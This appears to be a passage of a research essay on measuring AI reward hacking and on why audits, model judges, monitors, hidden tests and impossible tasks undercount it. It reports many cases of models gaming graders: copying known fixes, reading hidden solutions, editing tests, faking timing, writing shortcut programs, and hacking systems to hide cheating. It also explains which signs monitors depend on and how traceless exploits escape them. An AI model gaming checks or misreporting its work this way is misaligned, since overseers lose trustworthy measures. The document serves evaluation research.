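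The score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by less than one point when Cursor closed off the lookups. Yet ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports a separate audit by the company Datacurve, which found that the model had copied the known fix in about 25% of its passes on SWE-bench Pro. The two companies ran the model in different set-ups, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a score that barely moves is weak evidence that a policy rarely copied.

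Cursor's 63% is uncertain. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor and notes that attempts were more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. If a task's tests require something its description doesn't mention, an agent may be able to pass only by looking up the fix. Some of the 14-point drop could come from such tasks.

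### Programs that satisfy only the tests

Tests can also accept a program that doesn't do its job, because they cover only some of the situations it should handle. GSO is a benchmark that asks agents to make existing software run faster. To detect exploits, its developers had GPT-5 compare each agent's changes with the tests and an expert's solution several times, and took the majority verdict. On average, the detector labelled 30% of attempts as exploits. Exploits that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, so the tests caught only about two in five of the exploits the detector identified.

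In one case, the agent had to speed up a function that selects rows from a dataset. Selection is much faster when the row numbers are consecutive, but checking every number takes time. The agent's version checked only the first, middle and last. Given rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it treated them as consecutive and returned row 3 instead of row 7. None of the tests used a list like this. A better test would catch this program but wouldn't show whether it was an exploit or an honest error.

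GSO also requires an agent to achieve at least 95% of the expert's speed-up, which filtered out most of the remaining exploits. Between 1% and 5% of attempts still passed every check and were flagged as exploits by the detector. The developers refined the detector by checking hundreds of the exploits it had flagged, which helps reduce false alarms but doesn't reveal the exploits it missed.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for weak tests on a larger scale by telling agents to look for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the intended work. They confirmed that this was possible on 331 of the tasks, or about 18%. In 2,243 of the 3,632 exploiting runs they collected, the agent's program passed all the tests but contained no meaningful logic. Because the agents were told to cheat, these figures measure how vulnerable the tests are, not how often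 policies exploit them unprompted.

### Exploits that leave no trace

An auditor who searches the logs can find exploits that no test would reveal, but only if they leave a recognisable sign. A command that opens the version history, for example, is easy to find and hard to explain away. But if a policy writes a program that handles little beyond the visible test cases, and never states that this is its aim, the log will look like ordinary programming.

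*SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of very long software tasks, used a language model to audit 1,300 runs. The model read each run's log and the grader's output, then gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.85 or more meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate attempt to bypass the grader. The benchmark's defences blocked all 132 such runs that the audit identified, but this result excludes any attempts the audit missed.

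This is a good result for the defences, which included restrictions on internet access and an adversarial agent that searched each task for loopholes before it was added to the benchmark. But it does not measure how many exploits the audit missed. If another 20 runs had earned reward through exploits that left no trace, the audit would have counted them as honest passes and still reported 132 out of 132.

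The audit was also more likely to identify exploits that the defences blocked, because one way a run could attract suspicion was by setting off an alarm in the grader. An exploit that avoids the alarms is more likely to earn reward and less likely to be among the 132. *SWE-Marathon* states that its audit "cannot catch behavior tuning that leaves no trace, so the rates are lower bounds", and lists its false-negative rate, the share of exploits it misses, as unmeasured.

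### What a second audit reveals about the first

In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test logs for cheating. Some of the logs came from Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions in which the agent must find a secret string. Competitors had published solutions to many of the puzzles online. CAISI found four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the agent had solved a puzzle by finding its solution on the internet. These were 0.3% of the Cybench logs, the figure that Kouremetis compared with a much higher rate. People had checked each successful case, but CAISI warned that its search could still have missed some. Hamin and Edelman label the published rates as lower bounds.

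CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a fairly thorough search in which three models read each log alongside information about the official solution. The models worked from a list of the kinds of cheating already known to be a risk on the benchmark, with an "other" category for anything else. Such an audit is probably better at finding the listed kinds of cheating than new ones.

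Meerkat, a more recent system for searching large collections of agent logs, found nearly four times as many examples of reward hacking on Cybench as previous audits had. A ratio like this can put an upper limit on the coverage of an earlier audit. Suppose a first audit finds 4 exploits, and a second audit of the same runs finds 16, including the original 4. If all 16 are real, the runs contain at least 16 exploits, so the first audit's coverage was at most 4 out of 16, or 25%. In general:

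coverage of the first audit ≤ exploits found by the first audit / distinct exploits found by both audits together

If the second audit had found 16 exploits but none of the original 4, there would be at least 20, and the limit would fall to 20%. If the second audit also missed some exploits, the first audit's coverage was even lower. False alarms among the new finds would raise the limit. If 4 of the 12 additional exploits were false alarms, only 12 exploits in total would be real, and the limit would be 33%.

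Meerkat counted slightly less than four times as many exploits as the earlier audit, which means the earlier audit caught at most slightly more than a quarter of the exploits. This holds only if the finds are correct and both audits covered the same runs with the same definition of an exploit. An audit that covered more runs, or used a broader definition, could count four times as many exploits even if the earlier one had missed nothing. The comparison gives no maximum for Meerkat's own coverage and no minimum for either audit's, so neither count gives an upper bound on the true exploit rate.

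In 2025, METR checked the same set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs for exploits in two ways, by looking for unusually high scores and by having a model monitor the logs. People then reviewed what each method had flagged. The search for high scores found three exploiting runs and the monitor found four. Two of these runs were found by both methods, so there were at least five in total. The search therefore caught at most 60% of the exploiting runs, and the monitor at most 80%. METR concluded that the exploits it had found might be a significant underestimate, though it also described the monitor as crude and thought a much more accurate one might be feasible.

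METR found far more cases by reading every run in three families of tasks, but many of them were failed attempts. The search for high scores may have caught a much larger share of successful exploits than of failed attempts.

### Model judges and the policy's own explanation

A model judge can use everything in a log, including the policy's reasoning, so it can recognise exploits that no fixed rule describes. The judge in *EvilGenie* did well on unambiguous cases. But the clearest evidence of an exploit is often in the policy's reasoning, and a judge that relies on that reasoning may do much worse when it is missing or misleading.

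Bercovich and colleagues tested this with their 3,632 exploiting runs and 2,352 legitimate ones. They gave GPT-5.4 three versions of each exploiting run and asked it how suspicious the run was. They then set the threshold for suspicion so that GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate runs.

| What the judge received | Exploiting runs it flagged |
|---|---|
| The full log | 82% |
| The log with explicit mentions of cheating rewritten | 62% |
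| Only the agent's actions and their results | 44% |

The drop from 82% to 44% overstates the importance of the agent's reasoning. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) point out in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that the full log also contained the prompt that told the agent to cheat. An audit would not normally include such a prompt, so the 82% is unrealistically high. The drop from 62% to 44% more fairly measures what the judge lost without the agent's reasoning. Belenky and colleagues regard the 62% condition as the realistic one, since whoever runs an agent can usually record its reasoning. Their argument assumes that the recorded reasoning is honest enough to be useful.

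Belenky and colleagues also trained a much smaller and cheaper detector on the same collection. It flagged 83% of exploiting runs at the same false-alarm rate when it had the agent's reasoning, and 9% when they removed the reasoning. A version trained without the reasoning flagged 23%. The exploits it caught tended to involve commands that inspected the grader, such as searches for files with "check" or "verify" in their names. In the runs it missed, the agent mostly listed and read ordinary files, as it would when working honestly.

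Such differences in coverage change the measured rate. In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 accepted programs are exploits. A judge with the full log and 82% coverage would flag about 33 of them, and a judge with only the actions and 44% coverage would flag about 18. Each would also flag about 48 legitimate programs, so the raw measured rates would be about 8% and 7%, well above the true 4%. If people then removed the false alarms, the measured rate would be 3.3% with the full log and 1.8% with only the actions, for identical policy behaviour.

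Even the 44% may overestimate coverage, because a language model, with some manual checking, decided which runs counted as exploits. Any exploit that was mislabelled is missing from the 3,632 and may be among the 1,216 runs in which an agent told to cheat was labelled as solving the task legitimately. Agents told to cheat may also do so in different ways from agents that cheat on their own, which could make their exploits easier or harder to detect.

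### Human reviewers

Most of these audits use human judgement as the final reference. According to METR, an exploit can be easy to recognise when the model describes its strategy, but in other cases the reviewer has to know the task well and read the code carefully. In one METR example, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the memory of the running test for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. A comment in the code explained all this. Without the comment, a reviewer would have needed to understand how the scorer and the processor's timing worked.

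The length of the logs is another obstacle. In *SWE-Marathon*, the agents wrote an average of about 150,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, roughly the length of a long novel, not counting the files and test results they read. Nobody will read 1,300 logs of that length closely, so reviewers mostly check what a model has flagged. The audit then can't catch a larger share of exploits than the model does. If the model flags 60% of exploits and the reviewers correctly confirm 90% of those, the audit catches 54%.

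Sampling the unflagged runs would help, but the samples are often tiny. In a pilot with METR, OpenAI ran a classifier on the reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR received the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. Reviewers confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about exploits. But even if all 10 random cases were clean, up to about 30% of the remaining 2,737 could still contain exploits.

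People can also see an exploit without understanding its importance. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months in 2026 before a crash alerted the company. However, iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that an OpenAI team had seen one agent using a message board in May.

Auditors have rarely measured directly how often expert reviewers miss exploits. Doing so requires either a reference more reliable than the experts or exploits that the auditor already knows are there. METR expected the problem to grow and warned in 2025 that it might lose confidence in its own manual reviews.

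### How general the pattern is

The claim that every available reference misses some exploits is a strong generalisation from these audits, but it is not a theorem, and it is false for some narrow kinds of exploit. Comparing a test file before and after a run will reveal any change to it, a proof checker can rule out invalid proofs of a precisely stated claim, and a planted exploit can be set up to log every use. Each of these methods covers one kind of exploit very well but misses many others entirely.

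The published audits are also not a random sample. An auditor who finds four times as many exploits as a predecessor has more reason to publish than one who finds the same number. Several of the first checks were easy to improve on, since one was a test suite not designed to detect copying and another, METR's monitor, was an early attempt. A careful audit today could have much higher coverage than these examples suggest.

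Publication bias could exaggerate how much a typical audit misses, but it can't explain why audits using such different methods, on such different tasks, have missed exploits. A second audit that found nothing new wouldn't show that the first caught every exploit, because both might depend on the same sign, such as an incriminating remark in the policy's reasoning. Auditors should therefore assume that their reference misses some exploits unless they have specific evidence that it doesn't.

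## Checks that can catch a policy more capable than the checker

For some tasks, checking an answer takes much less skill than finding it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that every row, column and box of a finished grid contains each digit once. A wrong grid fails this check however skilled the solver is. If most work were like this, a policy could be far more capable than its auditors without surpassing their references, and measured exploit rates would usually be close to the true ones.

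A program can check a mathematical proof that it could never have found. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, went unproved for more than 160 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of it that was 17 million lines long. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one such program checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

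Outside mathematics, auditors have other advantages that don't require them to be as good at the task as the policy is. They choose the tasks, so they can plant a flaw and watch whether the policy exploits it, or set a task that nobody can complete honestly. They can also withhold information from the policy, such as some of the tests.

### The argument that checking is becoming harder than producing

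*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that checking a program is usually easier than writing one, but that coding agents are reversing this. Agents now produce complex programs easily, but it is still difficult to establish that a program does what the user wanted, partly because users often notice that they left out a requirement only when they see a program that violates it. Training makes this worse by rewarding the policy for finding cases where the grader and the user disagree. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed grader stays effective as policies improve, so developers must keep updating graders alongside them.

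A sudoku doesn't have this problem, because its rules state everything a solution requires. The argument therefore depends more on how completely someone can specify the task than on whether the policy or the checker is more skilled. In a footnote, the Qwen Team also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it computes what it should. But a grader doesn't need to decide every case, because it can accept only programs that come with a checkable proof. The theorem also held when policies were weak, so it can't explain a reversal.

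In the main experiment, the team trained a model to fix bugs in public software. They had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. With these protections in place, agents that tampered with the grading files passed only 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. Agents that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time. The team then added a monitor that compared each run's commands, network requests and file edits with a list of suspicious patterns, and penalised matches during training. A reviewing agent regularly read samples of new runs and added patterns to the list.

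On three versions of SWE-bench, the policy trained without the monitor passed and triggered the monitor in 28.6% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the policy trained with it. Passes that didn't trigger the monitor rose from 40.2% to 60.5% of runs. The measured exploit rate, as a share of all passes, fell from about 42% to about 0.9%.

The same monitor supplied the penalty and counted the exploits, so a policy that had learned exploits matching none of the patterns would also have scored well. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, which suggests that much of the improvement was real. A policy that gave up exploits should lose passes on some tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, while one that had merely switched to undetected exploits would have had no reason to lose them. Still, some of the 60.5% could be undetected exploits, and the 0.9% gives no upper bound on them.

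Another experiment tested model judges on entire software projects written from a description. For each of 104 descriptions, a judge scored up to four programs, and the Qwen Team checked whether the judge's top-scoring program also did best on the original project's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly 70% of the time. Weaker judges sometimes read the code without running it, repaired bugs before scoring, or excused failed tests. More detailed instructions raised one weaker judge's accuracy from 58% to 67%, but an even longer list of rules lowered it to 60%.

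These results show that judging open-ended software is hard, but not that it is harder than writing the software, because none of the experiments compares how well one model does both on the same tasks. The reversal that the Qwen Team argues for is plausible for work of this kind, but the team hasn't measured it.

### Formal proofs

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks them. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Alpöge's proof is in Lean, and one day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were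 correct.

Code can compile in Lean without proving what its author says it proves. The certification and Sutherland's checks ruled out the main ways this could happen:

| How a false proof might get accepted | Check that ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The code proves a different statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis |
| The code alters the definitions in the library | The Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte |
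| The code assumes the result as an extra axiom | The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| The code tampers with the checker | The checkers ran on an exported copy that could not execute anything |
| The checker has a bug | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

A check of this kind gives an upper bound on the share of outputs that are false proofs. If every output in a batch has such a certificate, none is a false proof, however capable the policy that wrote them. If only some have one, the rest could all be false. The check gives no useful lower bound, because a proof without a certificate may be unfinished rather than false.

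A Lean proof certifies only the formal statement in the code, which may not be the paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, so this was not an exploit. But a grader that accepted any paper whose code compiled would have accepted these papers without checking their main claims.

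Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, but a new theorem may need new definitions. If the policy writes them, a mistake or a deliberate loophole could make the theorem much easier to prove. More proof checkers wouldn't reveal the problem, since they would all correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

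Additional checkers do help with a different problem, a faulty checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a 2026 spike in newly found bugs in the Lean kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. Lean's developers now encourage a variety of checkers, 36 so far, in the hope that no two share a bug. But a flaw in Lean's logic itself could affect them all, since every checker implements it. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

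Even a perfect proof checker can't detect how the policy found a proof. If a task asks a policy to prove a known theorem without looking up the answer, a copied proof will pass just as an original one would. The upper bound applies to false proofs, so it limits exploits in general only when any valid proof would satisfy the task.

### Planted exploits

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant exploits in 21 text games. They list the exploits in advance and write a rule for each one that returns 1 if an action uses it and 0 otherwise. The agent can act only through software that applies these rules, so nobody has to interpret its behaviour afterwards. In a word-guessing game, a hidden file contains the answer, and the software flags any attempt to read it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that forbids placing a larger disk on a smaller one, a planted bug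 allows that move.

The average exploit rate across 12 models was 17%, where a series of three games counted as exploited if the model used the flaw at least once. A model's rate on one flaw poorly predicted its rate on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited the bugs in 36% of series but read hidden solutions in 2%, and it never read or edited its opponent's instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bugs in 8%, the lowest rate of any model, but read its opponent's instructions in 34%.

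Efroni and two co-authors applied the method to Terminal Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They put each task's official solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and logged every access to these files. The table gives the share of each agent's runs in which it opened at least one of them.

| Agent's model | No warning | Told to avoid any "hacking vulnerability" | Told not to read the folder |
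|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The measured rates of access to these files are exact, apart from sampling error, not just lower bounds. It is debatable whether every access was an exploit. A note in the folder says the files are for validating the benchmark, but it doesn't forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the work without them. A reader who considers this legitimate could use only the last column, where the instruction was explicit. Even there, GLM-5.2 ran the official solution in one task, reasoning that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.

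Efroni notes that the rates are only lower bounds for exploits in general, because the software records nothing when an agent exploits a flaw that nobody planted. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that agents told to look for exploits found them in 47 of the 89 tasks in an earlier version of Terminal Bench. Efroni used a later version with 28 revised tasks, which probably has fewer such flaws. Repairing a known flaw may also leave others open. In one task from another benchmark, agents could fool the grader with fake packages, processes or programs.

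A policy that suspects a trap could leave the planted files alone and exploit a different flaw. The recorded exploit rate would then be zero, which would be correct for the planted flaw but too low for the task as a whole.

### Impossible tasks

Auditors can also detect exploits by setting tasks that have no honest solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a prime-checking function to reject 7. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. An agent that obeys will fail, so a pass indicates an exploit.

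GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. In one ingenious exploit, a test required one value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text.

Detecting these exploits takes almost no skill, since the auditor only has to see that the tests passed. Model judges did much worse at recognising the same exploits from the logs. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50%. In one task, an agent had to stop a program from using outdated names for its settings, but the altered test required an outdated name. The agent satisfied the test and described its change as "backward compatibility", and Claude Opus 4 accepted the explanation. This strongly supports the objection that a weaker checker can catch a stronger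 policy, because a simple pass-or-fail check caught exploits that a much more sophisticated judge missed.

Every accepted output on an impossible task is an exploit by design, so the share of tasks that a policy passes equals its rate of successful exploits in the test, rather than only setting a lower bound. This holds only if the tasks really are impossible. Zhong and colleagues removed up to 8.8% of the altered SWE-bench tasks because the original solution, or no change at all, still passed. They couldn't run this check on their other set, LiveCodeBench, because it has no standard solutions. When they hid the tests from the agents, the pass rate on altered SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero. Accidental passes must therefore be rare, since hiding the tests wouldn't prevent them.

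Gabor and colleagues raise a different doubt in *EvilGenie*, arguing that correcting a wrong test may be what a user would want, even if the instructions forbid it. The rate also excludes failed attempts and can change with the instructions. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and report contradictory tests.

The results are weak evidence about ordinary tasks, where the policy can pass honestly. Efroni and colleagues ran four of their five models on other benchmarks and found that these models exploited 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks but at most 2% of the tasks in *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but exploited the impossible tasks least often. An auditor who had used only one of these benchmarks could have ranked the models in almost the reverse of the order given by another.

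### Information the policy does not have

A policy can copy the expected answers only if it can see them, so hidden tests catch copying no matter how capable the policy is. In *EvilGenie*, no program that relied on stored answers passed the held-out tests on any unambiguous problem, meaning one whose tests match its description and accept every correct answer.

Other programs did get past the held-out tests. Three of Claude Sonnet 4's programs used shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general but passed every visible and held-out test, because the tests covered too few situations. Gabor and colleagues classify such shortcuts as misbehaviour but not as clear exploits. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the test script, which they did count as an exploit, but its program was correct, so it also passed the held-out tests.

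Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classified seven of them as exploits, three as shortcuts and four as honest errors, mostly programs that ran too slowly. Treating all 14 as exploits would have doubled the exploit count.

Hidden tests alone therefore don't give a lower bound on the number of exploits, but the number of failures that people confirm as exploits does. The passes give an upper bound only on the number of programs that work solely on the visible cases. A few hidden tests can't rule out subtler problems, since a program that passes ten tests chosen at random could still fail on about a quarter of similar inputs.

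Two of the model judges in *EvilGenie*, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, made no errors on the unambiguous problems, although they were older than the policies they judged, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. This also suggests that a weaker checker can catch a stronger policy, but the policies produced only four known exploits on these problems, and a judge that catches all four could still have a true coverage as low as 40%. The known exploits included only those that some automated method had flagged, because people checked just a few of the other programs.

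The problems in *EvilGenie* come from programming contests, so the programs are short. The judges in *ImpossibleBench* also did well on contest problems, catching 86% to 89% of exploits, but they did much worse on the larger SWE-bench projects. A judge's success on short programs is therefore weak evidence that it will catch exploits in long ones.

Running a program can give a judge information that the code alone doesn't provide. The Qwen Team trained policies to build web pages using different judges. When the judges saw only code and screenshots, the policies learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that received recordings of someone clicking through the finished page did not reward length this way, and the policy trained with it got better test scores. This judge still covered only the actions it had chosen to record.

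Real-world outcomes provide information that nobody has when the policy submits its work. In Gray Swan's shared build cache scenario, the team whose file disappeared would notice when its next build failed, however convincing the agent's report was. The Qwen Team collected such evidence from 125,528 sessions between software engineers and a coding assistant. A model classified 20% of the engineers' replies after their first request as negative, 3.5% as positive and 77% as neutral.

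A negative reply from the engineer can reveal an error that the tests missed, but it doesn't show whether the assistant exploited anything. A neutral reply often means only that the engineer has moved on to the next request, so it doesn't show that the work is correct. Like hidden tests, later outcomes give a lower bound on the exploit rate once someone has confirmed which failures were exploits. They give no general upper bound, because some damage is discovered only years later or never.

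Hidden information also has to stay hidden, because a policy that breaks into the computer that stores hidden tests can use them like visible ones. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to do something similar.

### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

A reference can catch every exploit if the task has a formal statement complete enough that any output satisfying it is acceptable, and a sound checker that the policy can't tamper with. The exploit rate among certified outputs is then zero, and it stays at zero as policies become more capable.

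Developers could use checks of this kind for more programming tasks. In the earlier GSO example, an agent wrote a faster function for selecting rows. A grader that required proof that the new function always returns the same rows as the old one would have rejected it, without having to determine whether the mistake was honest. Writing such proofs used to be too much work for most software, but policies that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may make it much easier.

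But most software has to do more than anyone can state formally. "Keep the code easy to maintain", for example, lacks the exact meaning of "return the same rows". *The Verification Horizon* is most persuasive about requirements like this. A reference for them depends on somebody's judgement, and a capable policy may find work that satisfies the judge but not the user. A judge could still catch every exploit in a particular batch, but the auditor could not prove it. Planted flaws, impossible tasks and hidden tests would catch more exploits but would not provide that proof.

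A formal checker may be able to verify only some of a piece of work's requirements. The Lean and Mathlib communities were certain within a day that Alpöge's proof was correct. They still expect that mathematicians will need to explain the new ideas in its 17 million lines, and Lean can't check whether an explanation is good.

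## Whether the missed exploits can be estimated

Epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases, and biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake after catching only some of them. If the same methods worked for exploits, auditors could estimate the true rate instead of reporting a lower bound.

All of these methods rely on an assumption about the exploits nobody found, usually that they are like the found ones and were missed by chance. This is plausible for exploits that a tired reviewer or a careless judge overlooked. It is much less plausible when a policy can produce exploits that can't be detected with any available reference, because those exploits were not missed by chance.

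### Dividing by coverage

An auditor who knows a reference's coverage c and false-alarm rate f can solve the measurement equation for the true rate t, given the measured rate w. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978:

t = (w − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a judge recognised 80% of an older policy's exploits. It now flags 6% of a new policy's accepted outputs, and people confirm that every flagged output is an exploit. Dividing 6% by 80% gives an estimated exploit rate of 7.5%. But if the judge recognises only 30% of the new policy's exploits, the true rate is 20%, and the auditor still sees 6%.

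Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the measured rate and the judge's estimated error rates. The interval can be wide when c − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If coverage is 30% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate moves the estimate by four points.

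Lee and colleagues also show that the correction can stay unbiased when the calibration examples differ from the outputs under test. This would be very useful when exploits are rare, because an auditor could calibrate a judge on a collection in which half the outputs are exploits, then apply the correction to a policy that exploits the grader in 4% of its accepted outputs. However, the judge's verdict must depend only on the output's true label, which here is whether it is an exploit. This condition fails if one policy's exploits are harder to recognise than another's.

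This assumption can fail even on ordinary exam questions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B judge answers by two smaller models and measured the equivalent of c − f for each. The two values were similar in mathematics (0.64 and 0.67) but not in biology (0.18 and 0.53), although the judge and the type of question were the same for both models. Reusing one calibration for both could even produce a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one.

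Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before sharing a calibration. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires human labels on the outputs of the model under test. Its method keeps the judge's estimated error rates within ranges that those labels support, which reduced the mean squared error of the final estimates by up to about 9%. If the ranges exclude the judge's real error rates, the final estimates are biased. New labels therefore solve the problem only if the people who write them can recognise the new policy's exploits.

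### The error from reusing an old coverage figure

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact error from correcting one agent's results with error rates measured on others. They estimate success rates, but the same algebra applies to exploits. Suppose the auditor uses an old coverage c and false-alarm rate f, while the real values for the new policy are c′ and f′. With enough data, the corrected estimate differs from the true rate t by:

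bias = [t × (c′ − c) + (1 − t) × (f′ − f)] / (c − f)

In the example, t is 20%, coverage falls from 80% to 30%, and there are no false alarms. The bias is 20% × (−50%) / 80%, or −12.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 7.5% instead of 20%. The estimate is right only if the numerator is zero, which happens if neither error rate has changed or if extra false alarms happen to offset the extra misses.

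The bias can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second policy exploits the grader in 10% of its accepted outputs, and the judge still recognises 80% of these exploits. The corrected estimate for this policy is the true rate, 10%, but the estimate for the policy with a true rate of 20% is still 7.5%. The worse policy therefore looks better, because its exploits are harder to recognise.

Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can make the problem worse. If each call has an independent 80% chance of detecting an exploit, the majority of three calls will detect it about 90% of the time. If the chance is only 30%, the majority will detect it about 22% of the time. Using three calls for both policies in the first example would lower the estimate from 7.5% to 4.8%, further from the true 20%.

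Ameur and colleagues tested the correction in a partly synthetic simulation with four agents. They supplied the exact average error rates from the calibration runs, so the only remaining problem was that the agents under test produced different kinds of runs from those used for calibration. The estimates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time on average, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. The size of these errors depends on how the simulated judge's accuracy varied between runs, so the simulation shows that reusing calibration error rates can fail badly but doesn't establish how large the errors usually are.

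There is some evidence that the accuracy of real judges varies this much. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three judges that assessed web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

One remedy is to measure the judge's accuracy separately for short and long runs, or for different kinds of task. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 groups of runs, defined by length, task type and tool use. With 600 labelled runs, only 21% of the new agents' runs fell into groups with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800, the share rose to 80%.

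For groups without enough labels, they recommend reporting a range. In one example, 20% of an agent's runs were in such groups, so its success rate could be from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from the short runs gave 43.1%, which was below the range.

Grouping works only if the judge is equally accurate for every agent on runs with the same recorded features and the same true outcome. A policy that hides its exploits well would break this assumption, since two exploiting runs could have the same length, task and tools while only one is recognisable. Adding groups wouldn't help, because the auditor has no labelled examples of unrecognisable exploits to put in them.

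### What METR's labelled runs measure

Estimates of the share of exploits detected usually come from collections of labelled runs. METR built one called MALT from 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. Its best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the runs they were meant to detect, including 87% of those with reward hacking, while wrongly flagging 5% of benign runs.

MALT contains 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking. METR found them by looking for abnormal scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using models to classify runs. People then reviewed every example. The 87% detection rate therefore covers only exploits that people had already recognised. If an exploit earned a believable score and fooled the reviewers, it isn't among the examples, so missing it doesn't lower the monitors' measured detection rate.

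MALT also contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed benign without a thorough review. METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong, which would be nearly 500 runs, although some of those would involve behaviour other than exploits, such as giving up early. METR left these runs out when it tested the monitors. It also warns that, because of how it selected the runs, the share with each label does not measure how common that behaviour is.

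The monitors also missed some exploits that were obvious to people. In one run, an agent tasked with speeding up a program altered the clock so that the scorer would measure only a thousandth of the elapsed time. A monitor using OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero and reported no timer manipulation. METR thinks better prompts and models could fix many such failures, but warns that its results may overestimate the monitors' accuracy if models learn to hide their intentions better.

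When exploits are rare, the estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If a monitor with 87% coverage and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 6% of a policy's outputs, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true exploit rate of about 1.2%. If the false-alarm rate is really 4%, the formula gives 2.4%, and if it is 6%, the formula gives zero. Checking the flagged outputs by hand first, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

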